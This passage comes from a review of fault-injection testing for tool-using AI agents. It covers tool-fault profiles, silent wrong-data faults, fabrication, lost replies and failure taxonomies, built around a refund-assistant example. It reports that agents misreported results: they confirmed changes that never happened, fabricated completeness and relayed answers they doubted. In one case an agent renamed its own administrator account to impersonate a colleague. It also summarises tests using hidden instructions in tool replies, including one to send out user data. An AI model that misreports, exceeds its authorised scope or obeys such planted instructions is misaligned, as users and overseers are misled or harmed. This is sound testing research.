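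The MCP-Bench agent may have lost more points because it handles errors badly or because it met more of them. The number of errors is not an obvious explanation, since among runs with at least one fault, each further fault changed the score by only +0.06 points (interval −0.004 to 0.12). But agents that keep calling tools may meet more faults and also collect more partial results, which could offset the harm from the faults.

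The design also put the MCP-Bench agent at a disadvantage, because its usual response is to call a different tool, which cannot help when every tool on the server has the same fault. If only the order lookup failed and the shop had a second way to find an order, switching tools would be the right response, and the framework that switches most might do best.

### Why so few temporary faults fired

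Transient and intermittent faults have 8.7% of the weight, so they might be expected to make up about 166 of the 1,905 faults that fired. Only six intermittent and three transient faults did fire. Van der Kouwe and colleagues would call this a gap between the input faultload and the output faultload. The first fault to fire in each run was consistent with the weights once intermittent faults were left out (p = 0.22), so random selection did not cause the gap.

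One reason is that the weights apply to selections, and a single selection can produce many faults. The injector selects an entry at the first tool call of a run. A permanent fault fires on that call and every later matching call, but a transient fault fires only once. Suppose 100 runs make five matching tool calls each, and 99 runs get a permanent fault while one gets a transient fault. The permanent faults fire 495 times and the transient fault fires once, so transient faults make up 1% of selections but only 0.2% of the faults that fire.

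The agent's behaviour further distorts the mix of faults. Permanent incorrect outputs have 12.5% of the weight but made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. Agents receive these outputs as successes and keep calling tools, so runs with this fault averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent explicit errors.

The second reason is that the intermittent schedule in the released program fires less often than its formula implies. The formula describes a tool that alternates between a correct phase and a faulty phase. At each call, a correct tool becomes faulty with probability *a*, and a faulty tool recovers with probability *d*. In the long run, the share of faulty calls is

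*a* / (*a* + *d*).

For delayed responses, the researchers set this share to the proportion of recurring delays that GPT-4o labelled intermittent, 51 / (51 + 157) = 24.5%. They chose *d* = 0.3 by hand because bug reports rarely say how many calls in a row failed. This gives *a* = 0.3 × 51/157 ≈ 0.0975, so *a* / (*a* + *d*) = 0.0975 / 0.3975 = 24.5%.

The released injector uses the same two numbers differently. Once it selects an intermittent delay, it delays each call with probability *a* until it drops that entry. From the second call on, it drops the entry with probability *d* per call and then selects a new one.

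| | Formula | Released injector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls delayed | 24.5% | 9.75% while the entry is held |
| Chance that the call after a delayed one is also delayed | 70% | Less than 10% |

The injector holds an entry for 1 + 1/0.3 ≈ 4.3 calls on average, so one selection causes about 4.3 × 0.0975 = 0.42 delays. Most selections cause no delays, and the bursts that define an intermittent fault have largely disappeared.

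Delays have the highest *a* of the six failure modes. Explicit errors make up most of the intermittent weight. Their *a* is 0.0221, and selecting one produces an error about one time in ten. Across all six modes, an intermittent selection produces an average of about 0.13 faults. Of the 421 runs that called a tool, about 34 should have started with an intermittent entry, which would give four or five intermittent faults, and the log contains six. Runs were also short, with a median of two tool calls, and many ended before the injector dropped its first entry.

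The 60% loss is still valid despite this mismatch, because it compares runs assigned to faults with runs assigned to none. But the mismatch means the experiment provides almost no information about temporary faults, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge. Running the same profile for longer would be a poor remedy, because an intermittent delay has a weight of 51 / 13,824 and it would take about 64,000 selections to expect 100 such delays. A separate experiment with only temporary faults would need far fewer selections.

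### What bug reports say about persistence

Even with perfect fidelity, permanent faults would carry 91.3% of the weight, and there are good reasons to doubt that real tool faults are permanent this often. A permanent fault blocks a developer until somebody fixes it, and it is easy to reproduce for a bug report. Few people will report a lookup that fails once and works ten seconds later.

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents encounter 900 transient faults and 100 permanent ones. If developers report half of the permanent faults but only 1 in 200 of the transient ones, the tracker will contain 50 reports of permanent faults and four or five of transient ones. About 92% of the reports would then describe permanent faults, close to the figure in the profile, even though only 10% of the faults were permanent. Each bug report also counts once, however many users the fault affected.

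In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo wrote that most production incidents are transient, but he gave no measurements. His later paper defends the permanent-heavy mix by citing 520 software faults from NASA missions, of which 61.4% were reproducible Bohrbugs. This is weak support, because the figure is well below 91.3% and a rate limit or a broken network connection isn't a bug in the tool's code. Iannillo and colleagues accept that public reports favour persistent faults and call their mix a stress profile.

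The word "permanent" also means something different in a bug report than in MCP-Injector. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a note-taking server that returned nothing for addresses containing an underscore but worked for similar addresses with a hyphen. Like the voucher bug in the refund assistant's order database, this bug was permanent but affected only some calls. MCP-Injector turns a report of a permanent bug into a fault on every call to every tool, which is much more severe than either bug.

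### Tool errors in production

The 18 weights don't give the probability that a call fails, which has to come from logs of real calls.

Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* reports that 910 of 4,187 calls (21.7%) failed over 13 days in August 2026. The calls went through software that the company sells to connect agents to tools. Pipeworx's *How we cut our MCP gateway's error rate from 28% to 7%* reports a similar rate for another small vendor, where 27.6% of 1,579 calls failed in a week. The causes of failure included rate limits at the data sources and agents that called the wrong one of several similar tools. Pipeworx then fixed many of the causes, so that rate was soon out of date.

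Neither rate should be treated as typical. On Aident AI's platform, the daily share of successful calls ranged from 52.2% to 94.5%, although the worst days had little traffic. Error rates also depend on the model. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks without injected faults, 2.3% of tool calls returned errors with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tools were the same, so some of these errors must have resulted from the calls themselves. The agents recovered from most errors within the same run, so the tools cannot all have failed permanently.

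Aident AI's log does not show how long production faults last, which would be more useful to know. It records 84.6% of the failures only as "action error", which covers anything from a network problem to an invalid request. Most of the rest involved missing credits, a disconnected service or a missing approval, which repeating the call would not fix. The share of permanent faults could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 100%.

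The evidence of temporary faults is better for calls to models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, reports that 5% of model calls failed in February 2026 and 2% in March. Exceeded rate limits caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March. A rate limit usually clears if the caller waits, so a faultload for model calls should contain many faults that clear with waiting. Tools may behave differently, but they often depend on web services with similar limits.

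Production logs also miss some faults. Aident AI counts only calls that reached a recorded end, which excludes those that hang forever, and it counts a call that returns a wrong price as a success if it completed normally. The log does help with the length of a delay, which the bug reports could not supply. The median successful call took 2.5 seconds, and 95% finished within 18.4 seconds, so a 30-second delay would be unusually long on that platform but not absurd.

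### The six checks for tool faults

| Check | MCP-Injector's profile | What the online shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Covers six failure modes, but not shortened replies or changed tool interfaces | Add the failures in its own logs |
| Frequency | Matches shares of public reports | Count failed calls per 1,000 calls |
| Location | Hits every tool on the server | Break one tool, or one kind of order |
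| Persistence | 91.3% permanent by weight, 99.5% among faults that fired | Count how many calls in a row fail |
| Effect | Returns a structured error message | Replay error replies saved from real calls |
| Fidelity | Logs every fault, but the mix differs from the weights | Adjust the weights until the log matches the plan |

The effect check needs care because harnesses treat marked and unmarked errors differently. MCP lets a tool mark its reply as an error, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists several frameworks that act on failed calls. For example, a plug-in for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what went wrong. But Owotogbe and colleagues found servers that reported success after the tool had failed. An injector that always marks its errors would make the plug-in look more effective than it is with those servers.

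To model persistence, the shop could keep the two-phase formula and take both numbers from its logs. Suppose 0.3% of order lookups fail, in runs that average five calls. Then *d* = 1/5 = 0.2, and *a* must be about 0.0006 to give a long-run failure rate of 0.3%. A new run of failures would start only about once every 1,700 calls, so a short test would probably contain none. The tester can raise *a* for the experiment, keep *d* at 0.2 so that runs last as long as real ones, and afterwards use the real rate to estimate how many refunds will go wrong.

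## Tools that return believable wrong data

Agents handle plausible wrong outputs, such as a success message for a payment that was never made, much worse than explicit errors. MCP-Injector's profile gives these outputs about 14% of the weight, far less than it gives explicit errors.

### A booking change that never happened

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reservation tool that fails silently. A traveller asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The agent calls the update tool, which returns "success" but leaves the reservation unchanged. The tool that displays reservations still works, so the agent can use it to find out that nothing changed.

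An agent that reads the reservation before answering sees the old flight and can try again or tell the traveller about the problem. If it confirms the change first and reads the reservation afterwards, it has already misinformed the traveller and can only correct itself. If it never reads the reservation, the traveller is left to discover the mistake, perhaps at the airport.

He and colleagues tested this fault and three others in the simulated shop and airline of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They chose 30 cases per fault and used five agent configurations: two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Claude Sonnet 5. They introduced faults for each model only in tasks that it had solved without one, which gave 1,191 runs with a fault. The table covers each model's first run of each case, excluding some control cases and runs that the researchers could not classify.

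| Fault | What contradicts the false information | Runs that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| The return flight has too early a date | The outbound flight, in the same reply | 149 of 149 |
| A payment has the wrong category | The payment's identifier, in the same reply | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item has the wrong option, such as another colour | The product record | 47 of 58 |
| The tool reports a change it did not make | The reservation | 101 of 141 |

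He et al. use the term "adoption" for runs in which the agent treated the false information as true in a message or a tool call. The most striking result was for the return date. The agents used the false date every time, even though the reply already contained the contradiction.

### Why adoption does not mean ignoring evidence

For the unmade change, the adoption rate is 101/141, or 72%. Most of the agents in those 101 runs had not seen the true reservation, so the rate does not measure how often agents ignored it. He and colleagues report when each of the 101 runs received the contrary evidence, and the totals can be calculated from their percentages for each model.

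| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the reply | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Only the 17 runs in the first row support the claim that an agent relied on the false reply despite having the evidence, a rate of 17/57, or 30%. In the other 84 runs, the agent failed to look in time, although it could have done so. He and colleagues included a case only after showing that an agent could obtain the evidence in time with its normal tools.

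The difference matters when comparing models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false reply in every run. But DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in any of its 30 runs, so those runs don't show whether it would have ignored the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra saw it in time in only two of its 25 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false reply in one. The published counts imply that at least 13 of the 17 runs came from a single model, DeepSeek Flash.

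If the agent doesn't check whether a reservation changed, the harness can read the reservation after every attempted change and add the result to the prompt. If the agent sees that the change failed and still reports success, the harness needs a rule that blocks the message. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, adds a third possibility, that an agent may check and receive more wrong data. The final answer is wrong in all three cases, so a tester has to read the whole transcript to tell them apart.

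Whether an agent checks a tool's reply also depends on the interface. In a paired experiment with four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue to re-read the reservation. The number of runs that re-read it fell from 61 to 18 of 115, and all 18 did so only after using the false reply. The number that adopted the false reply rose from 76 to all 115. Since the models were the same in both conditions, the adoption rate depends on the tool's interface as well as the model.

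A late check did help correct the agent's final position. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence afterwards, it no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. It still endorsed the claim in 14 of the 17 runs where it had seen the evidence first. These comparisons are descriptive because the agents decided when to check. Correcting a statement also doesn't undo actions outside the conversation. If the refund assistant has already closed the case in the shop's records, an apology in the chat will not reopen it.

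### When the model could have known better

Relying on a tool is normally right, since tools supply information that the model lacks. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, therefore use a second measure, the override rate. This is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly at least twice in three earlier attempts without a tool.

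They tested 14 models with three tools and replaced the relevant part of each reply with a plausible wrong value.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, for example, but several named the monkey Albert II after receiving altered search results. The problem also affected stronger models. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of about one half and override rates between 33% and 40%. Some reasoning transcripts expressed doubt about the tool's reply and even included the correct answer, but the agent still gave the user the wrong answer without a warning.

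The override rate means little for an order lookup, because no model learned the price of order 4417 in training. The refund assistant can catch a wrong price only by comparing it with another source, such as the payment record or the customer's message.

### Loud and silent faults in the same tasks

A tester needs to inject silent faults and explicit errors into the same tasks to compare them fairly. Kraishan (2026) did this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, using 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated file systems, travel bookings and other services run as real programs. He tested a reasoning model and an ordinary model from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families.

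Each run contained at most one fault. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, all of which returned an error message. The silent fault changed a value but kept its format, for instance by shifting a number 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% of trials with a silent fault, and 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. If agents also report a problem in 26.8% of trials with a fault for reasons unrelated to the fault, they notice only about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44% of silent faults, compared with 88% of loud ones.

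The three loud faults had nearly identical detection rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although they require different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond much more to the error message than to the content. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, for example by checking whether a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank.

The silent fault hardly changed the final state of the simulated services. Runs with the fault ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. A wrong value that an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing any record. The small difference is less reassuring for the refund assistant, because it copies the price it reads into a payment.

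Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, cover more kinds of fault. Their program records the replies from an agent's tools, then reruns the task with one reply altered. They wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types and ran them with five configurations: Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows how many of the 50 runs per fault type passed.

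| Visible fault | Passed | Bad data | Passed | Malicious content | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 43 | Outdated value | 25 | Hidden instruction in a reply | 50 |
| Server error | 47 | Two tools disagree | 26 | Hidden instruction in a tool's description | 46 |
| Permission denied | 44 | Answer to another question | 23 | Invented fact | 49 |
| Renamed field | 50 | Empty reply without an error | 21 | Instruction to send out user data | 39 |

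Every configuration did worst in the bad data category, which had 95 passes in 200 runs, compared with 184 in each of the other two categories. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population, and the altered tool reply gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with its year. Three configurations presented that figure as current, while two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

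Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An agent given an outdated value has to warn the user to pass, but an agent given an invented fact only has to avoid repeating it. An agent that used neither value and wrote no warning could pass the invented-fact test and fail the outdated-value test.

Mazumder and Lia also tested defences on Llama, the weakest agent. Retrying raised its score on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its score on outdated values stayed at 3 or 4 of 10 because only an error triggers a retry. Retrying also raised the score on denied permissions from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, because the injector alters a single reply, whereas a real lack of permission would normally persist.

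### Partial data and invented answers

A tool can also return correct data with some of it missing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built 30 tasks on real files, small databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault into the work of four agents: two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, they classified each answer as correct, as an honest failure, or as a fabrication, meaning that it asserted wrong or unsupported values. (Models also invent results when no tool has failed, which is an error of the model itself.)

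| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this error, because the agent correctly summed the rows it received and invented only the claim that they were all the rows.

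The 38.3% probably understates the effect of partial data. The fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the reply already had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, their fabrication rate would be about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues altered the same call in three ways to test whether the content of the reply caused the difference. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

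Instructions did little for faults the agent had not noticed. A line telling agents never to invent data lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. Kraishan similarly found no benefit from asking two Claude models to check each result. Yang and colleagues, however, got models to accept fewer wrong replies by instructing them to verify what tools returned, possibly because the models often knew the answer or could work it out, and so could compare it with the reply.

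The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan's reasoning models detected faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. These results could both be right, because removing written reasoning from one model is a different experiment from comparing two separately trained models. Neither result supports choosing a reasoning model as a defence against wrong data.

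Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, which combines a stronger model with code that checks whether the numbers in an answer match the tools' replies. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted, because it acts only after an error. Checking the numbers doesn't catch the problem either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. A better check for the shop would be to query the database for the expected number of rows.

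### Lost replies and repeated payments

An action can also take effect without the caller receiving a response, which is the opposite of a false success. A retry can then pay the same refund twice. Giving each refund a unique number prevents the second payment by making the request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. But the assistant still doesn't know whether the first payment happened.

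Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the two problems separately. He saved 96 responses that two models gave in 24 constructed cases, such as updating a support ticket. He then replayed them in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, crashing the software or repeating requests at chosen moments. No model ran during these trials, so they test the harness and not how a model would react to a lost reply.

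Three simple harnesses each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version did so in none. The full version records every action, gives each one a fixed number that the target checks, and queries the target after a crash to find out whether the action took effect, a step Xu calls reconciliation. Without reconciliation, the harness still repeated no actions, but the outcome was left unknown after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action.

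In a later experiment with lost or late replies, the simple harnesses always repeated new alerts and ticket updates. Changes that required the case to be in a particular state never took effect twice, because the target refused the second attempt. A payment service that refuses to refund an order twice would similarly protect even a careless harness.

The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its trials reuse the same 24 cases, so they cover a narrower range of situations than their large number suggests.

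Reconciliation would also catch the false success that He and colleagues describe, provided the harness reads the record after a reported success as well as after a crash. Retrying with the same refund number might not fix the problem, because if the payment service had stored the number without sending the money, it could reject the retry as a duplicate.

### Labels from model judges

Many of these results depend on another language model to decide what the agent did. For Kraishan's detection rates, a model judged whether the agent had treated a result as a problem. Its agreement with a human on 92 trials had a kappa of 0.69, or 0.47 with a third category for agents that noticed a problem but explained it away. An agent that noticed something but wrote nothing about it counts as not noticing.

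Kappa was 0.58 when Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort runs into behaviours such as retry loops and drifting from the goal. It was 0.91 when the same models only compared the final answer with the correct one. In *AgentCheck*, a model judge labelled 52% of runs as cases where the agent passed the faulty data on, while fixed rules failed only 23%. Mazumder and Lia treat the judge's figure as an upper bound, even though the judge's labels agreed with those of two people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

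He et al. had three people review 120 runs and compared automatic methods with their judgments. AgentRx, a diagnosis tool and one of the best methods, found 93% of the runs in which an agent relied on a false reply after seeing contrary evidence, but only 9% of those in which the agent saw no such evidence. Without contrary evidence, the transcript looks like a normal successful conversation, so the reply that misled the agent may also mislead a judge. AgentRx also wrongly flagged the agent in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had not relied on the false reply.

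A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing outcomes. A tester who injects a false success knows that the payment never happened, so a program can check whether the assistant told the customer that it did, or tried the payment again.

### Faults that nobody reports

A tester knows which value each of these faults changed and what the correct value was, while most incident records give less detail. But the frequency of these faults in real use is poorly known. A wrong price enters a bug tracker only if somebody notices it, traces it to the tool and writes a report. The 14% share in MCP-Injector's profile is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. Production logs such as Aident AI's miss such errors too.

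Targeted tests can reveal silent faults. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited biological databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. A model compared documentation, release notes and bug reports to identify possible gaps. An agent then ran queries aimed at each gap, and two of the researchers repeated the tests by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 tools. Most arose in the databases' programming interfaces (52) or in the wrappers that connect those interfaces to agents (25).

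Singh and colleagues point out that every test targeted a suspected weakness, so 91 of 198 is not a failure rate. It is also debatable whether some of the 91 are faults. If an interface's specification doesn't include a field, leaving that field out is correct service, and the fault may lie in the wrapper's description or in the agent's claim that its data is complete.

The audit is more useful for checking the types of fault. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, compared with 20 for problems with searching, filtering and ranking and six for mismatched or ambiguous data. Many experiments instead replace a correct value with a wrong one. Partial replies like those of Kaynar and colleagues may be closer to how these tools fail, although biological databases are a narrow sample.

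The online shop can measure some silent faults without waiting for complaints. At the end of each day, it can find every false success by comparing each "success" from the payment service with the money that left its account. Employees could also check the prices in a random sample of replies against the original orders. If 1,000 replies contain no price errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%, since a rate of 0.3% would produce no errors in 1,000 replies only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

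| Check | False success | Wrong or outdated value | Partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Owotogbe and colleagues found it in MCP servers | Appears in public bug reports | Common in the audit by Singh and colleagues |
| Frequency | Compare replies with bank records | Check a random sample of replies | Compare row counts with the database |
| Location | Calls that change a record | Fields that affect a payment | Long lists and optional fields |
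| Persistence | Find out whether a retry also fails | Until the stored copy is refreshed | Often the same rows every time |
| Effect | Leave the true record readable if it is in reality | Copy the errors found in the sample | Keep any notice that more rows exist |
| Fidelity | Record when the agent saw the true record | Count the altered values that the agent used | Count the replies that really lost data |

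As with injected boundary values, the test result can depend on which wrong price the tester injects. Kraishan's changes would turn €45 into at least €54 or at most €36, and a harness that never refunds more than the customer paid would stop only the higher price. If the wrong prices in the shop's sample are mostly old ones from before a price increase, the tester should inject lower prices.

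## Errors that begin in the model

A model can write a well-formed refund call that breaks the shop's rules even when the customer typed the right order number, the tools returned correct data, the hardware worked, and the harness passed everything on accurately.

### Three requests under one refund policy

Suppose the shop's policy gives customers a full refund for goods that arrive broken if they report the damage within 14 days of delivery. For regular customers, the assistant may also accept a report that is "slightly late". A new customer reports broken headphones after 21 days, and the model miscounts the days and pays the refund. A regular customer reports on day 19, and the model refuses the refund. A third person received the headphones as a gift and asks for the refund on her own card. The policy doesn't mention this case, and the model agrees.

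A wrong answer can be described as a failure of the model, caused by a fault that training left in its weights. This description fits the new customer's case, because the policy makes clear what correct service was. The fault remains a hypothesis, since nobody can identify the weights responsible. If the prompt never gave today's date, the fault might be in the prompt instead. A tester can add the date and run the request several times. If the miscounting stops, the fault was in the harness. The description fits the regular customer's case only if the shop's employees would agree on what "slightly late" means. In the gift recipient's case, the fault is a gap in the policy.

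From the harness's side, an external fault caused the payment to the new customer, whatever produced the refund call. The vulnerability is that the harness never compares the two dates, which would take one line of code. Classifying the fault this way doesn't require a theory of what went wrong in training, but somebody still has to decide which outputs are wrong. In the regular customer's case, the harness has nothing to compare the model's decision with.

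The shop can define when the model has failed by setting a limit, such as mistakes in at most 1% of clear-cut refund cases. One miscount is then within the specification, but 30 mistakes in 1,000 such cases would be a failure, because a model that met the limit would rarely make more than 17. If the provider never promised correct refund decisions, a sceptic could argue that occasional mistakes are expected behaviour and that the fault is the shop's design, which pays out money on unchecked output. That is a useful warning to the shop, but taken literally it would excuse a model that got every refund wrong.

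| Request | Failure of the model | External fault for the harness | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer, day 21, paid | Yes, if the prompt gave both dates | Yes, and a date check would stop it | Yes, while mistakes stay within the limit |
| Regular customer, day 19, refused | Only if employees agree on the rule | Only if the shop defines "slightly late" | Yes, since the shop left the decision to the model |
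| Gift recipient, paid | No, the policy has a gap | Only if refunds must go to the original card | Yes, since the shop gave no rule |

The two descriptions are compatible. A provider that wants to improve its training needs the first, while a tester who injects faults can use the second because it requires only a wrong output, not its cause.

The shop can also specify much of the assistant's task without settling every disputed refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by its intended outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the authorised actions and the budget. The refund assistant might be allowed to read orders and pay refunds, but never to pay more than the customer did or to edit an account. In one run described in the paper, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed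 its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Renaming the account was a failure under any interpretation of the task, because the task did not authorise it. In 2026 several laboratories reported agents acting outside their authorised scope, a failure that injecting faults from outside does not reproduce.

### MAST, a taxonomy built from execution traces

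Researchers can find out which mistakes agents make by reading their execution traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) for systems in which several agents with different roles share a task. They developed a taxonomy called MAST from 150 traces and applied it to 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general tasks. Human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to label the 1,642 traces, and its labels agreed with those of experts at a kappa of 0.77.

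MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories.

| System design (44.2%) | Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Task verification (23.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition (15.7%) | Reasoning and action don't match (13.2%) | Incorrect verification (9.1%) |
| Unaware of when to stop (12.4%) | Task derailment (7.4%) | No or incomplete verification (8.2%) |
| Disobeys the task specification (11.8%) | Fails to ask for clarification (6.8%) | Stops too early (6.2%) |
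| Loss of conversation history (2.8%) | Conversation reset (2.2%) | |
| Disobeys its role (1.5%) | Ignores another agent's input (1.9%) | |
| | Withholds information (0.85%) | |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels rather than of runs, which can each have several labels. On a smaller set of 210 traces, Cemri and colleagues report 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories. Neither set of figures applies directly to the refund assistant, which has only one agent. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several modes in the middle column can occur only when agents communicate with each other.

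Most of the modes are symptoms, although the category names sound like causes. Suppose the refund assistant looks up order 4417 six times. The prompt may lack a stopping condition, the harness may have dropped the earlier replies, or the model may have ignored them. All three would count as step repetition. Only loss of history, conversation reset and missing verification resemble something a tester could cause directly, by deleting messages, restarting the conversation or removing a check. Together they make up 13.2% of the labels.

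Wang and colleagues found that a MAST label is a poor guide to where an error began. In 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, they looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure and also assigned MAST labels, an average of 2.9 per run. In the 44 runs labeled "incorrect verification", the earliest such fault was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two.

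The origins of errors are more useful for fault injection than the labels. In 42% of the 95 runs, the error began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% it began with a fabrication, such as a fact the agent had never looked up. In the 88 runs from the public Who&When collection, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, so a tester who alters only the final answer would miss most of the damage that an early mistake can do.

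These origins are less certain than the percentages make them seem, because Claude, a model, annotated them, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of its agreement with people. The origin Claude chose was within one step of the "decisive" step chosen by human annotators in 52 of the 88 runs, but the two can differ because a decisive step may only carry out an earlier mistake. People also find such judgements hard. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators' agreement on the step where a failure began was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, before they discussed their choices. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 when they had to choose one main category from four that the researchers had derived from MAST.

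Some errors that appear to come from the model begin elsewhere in the system. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels assign the error to the coordinating agent in four of those 25 runs and to other agents in 21. Counting the labels would therefore give 25 agent errors, although the fault was in the service and the harness.

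### What supports the fifteen-mode list

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, published in November 2025, covers more of the system than MAST. It lists five reasoning failures, such as hallucination and overconfidence; five input and context failures, such as ambiguous prompts and lost history; and five operational failures, such as broken tools and violated business rules. MAST has no failure mode for a tool that stops working or for a company that switches to a cheaper, weaker model.

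The list has much less evidence behind it, because it synthesizes other publications and has no traces, labelling procedure or failure rates of its own. Six of its fifteen modes describe the failure using the name of a MAST mode, such as step repetition, task derailment or conversation reset, so the overlap between the two lists does not independently confirm either one.

The newer list also gives causes for these symptoms, attributing task derailment to conflicting instructions and the failure to ask for clarification to ambiguous or incomplete prompts. Both explanations are plausible, but the records of Wang and colleagues give them little support. Of 12 runs in which an agent failed to ask for clarification, two began with a defective task description and five with a faulty handoff between agents. Of 15 derailed runs, three began with a defective description and six with a faulty handoff.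 The numbers are small, and single-agent systems have no handoffs, but these runs show that the same symptom can have other causes.

The paper's abstract includes version drift, a change in behaviour after a model update, among the failure modes, but the numbered list does not. The shop could still use the fifteen modes as a checklist of what could go wrong with the refund assistant, though it would need another source for how often each one occurs.

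### Replaying recorded mistakes

A tester can inject a mistake at the model's output, much as older tools injected errors at a software component's interface. The simplest method is to replay recorded outputs, as in the tests for harness bugs. The shop's employees review a random sample of past decisions and save the wrong ones, such as the refund call for the new customer. The tester then puts a saved call into a similar conversation.

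The replayed mistake is real, so it satisfies the type check, but it can behave differently in the test from a mistake the model makes itself. If the harness rejects the call and asks again, the model will probably write a correct one, because it didn't make the original mistake. A model that had miscounted the days itself may miscount them again. The replay would therefore make retries look more effective than they are, unless the tester replays the same mistake at every attempt or measures how often the model repeats it and replays it at that rate.

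A recorded output also has to match the conversation in which it is replayed. If the saved call names order 3902 but the customer is writing about order 4417, even a harness with weak checks might block it. The tester has to change the order number and leave the original mistake in place.

### Inserting a wrong argument

The tester can instead let the model write a correct tool call, then change one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as order 4417 to 4471. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. His injector changed one argument in the model's first tool call before the call ran, for example replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The agent then received the reply to the altered call and carried on.

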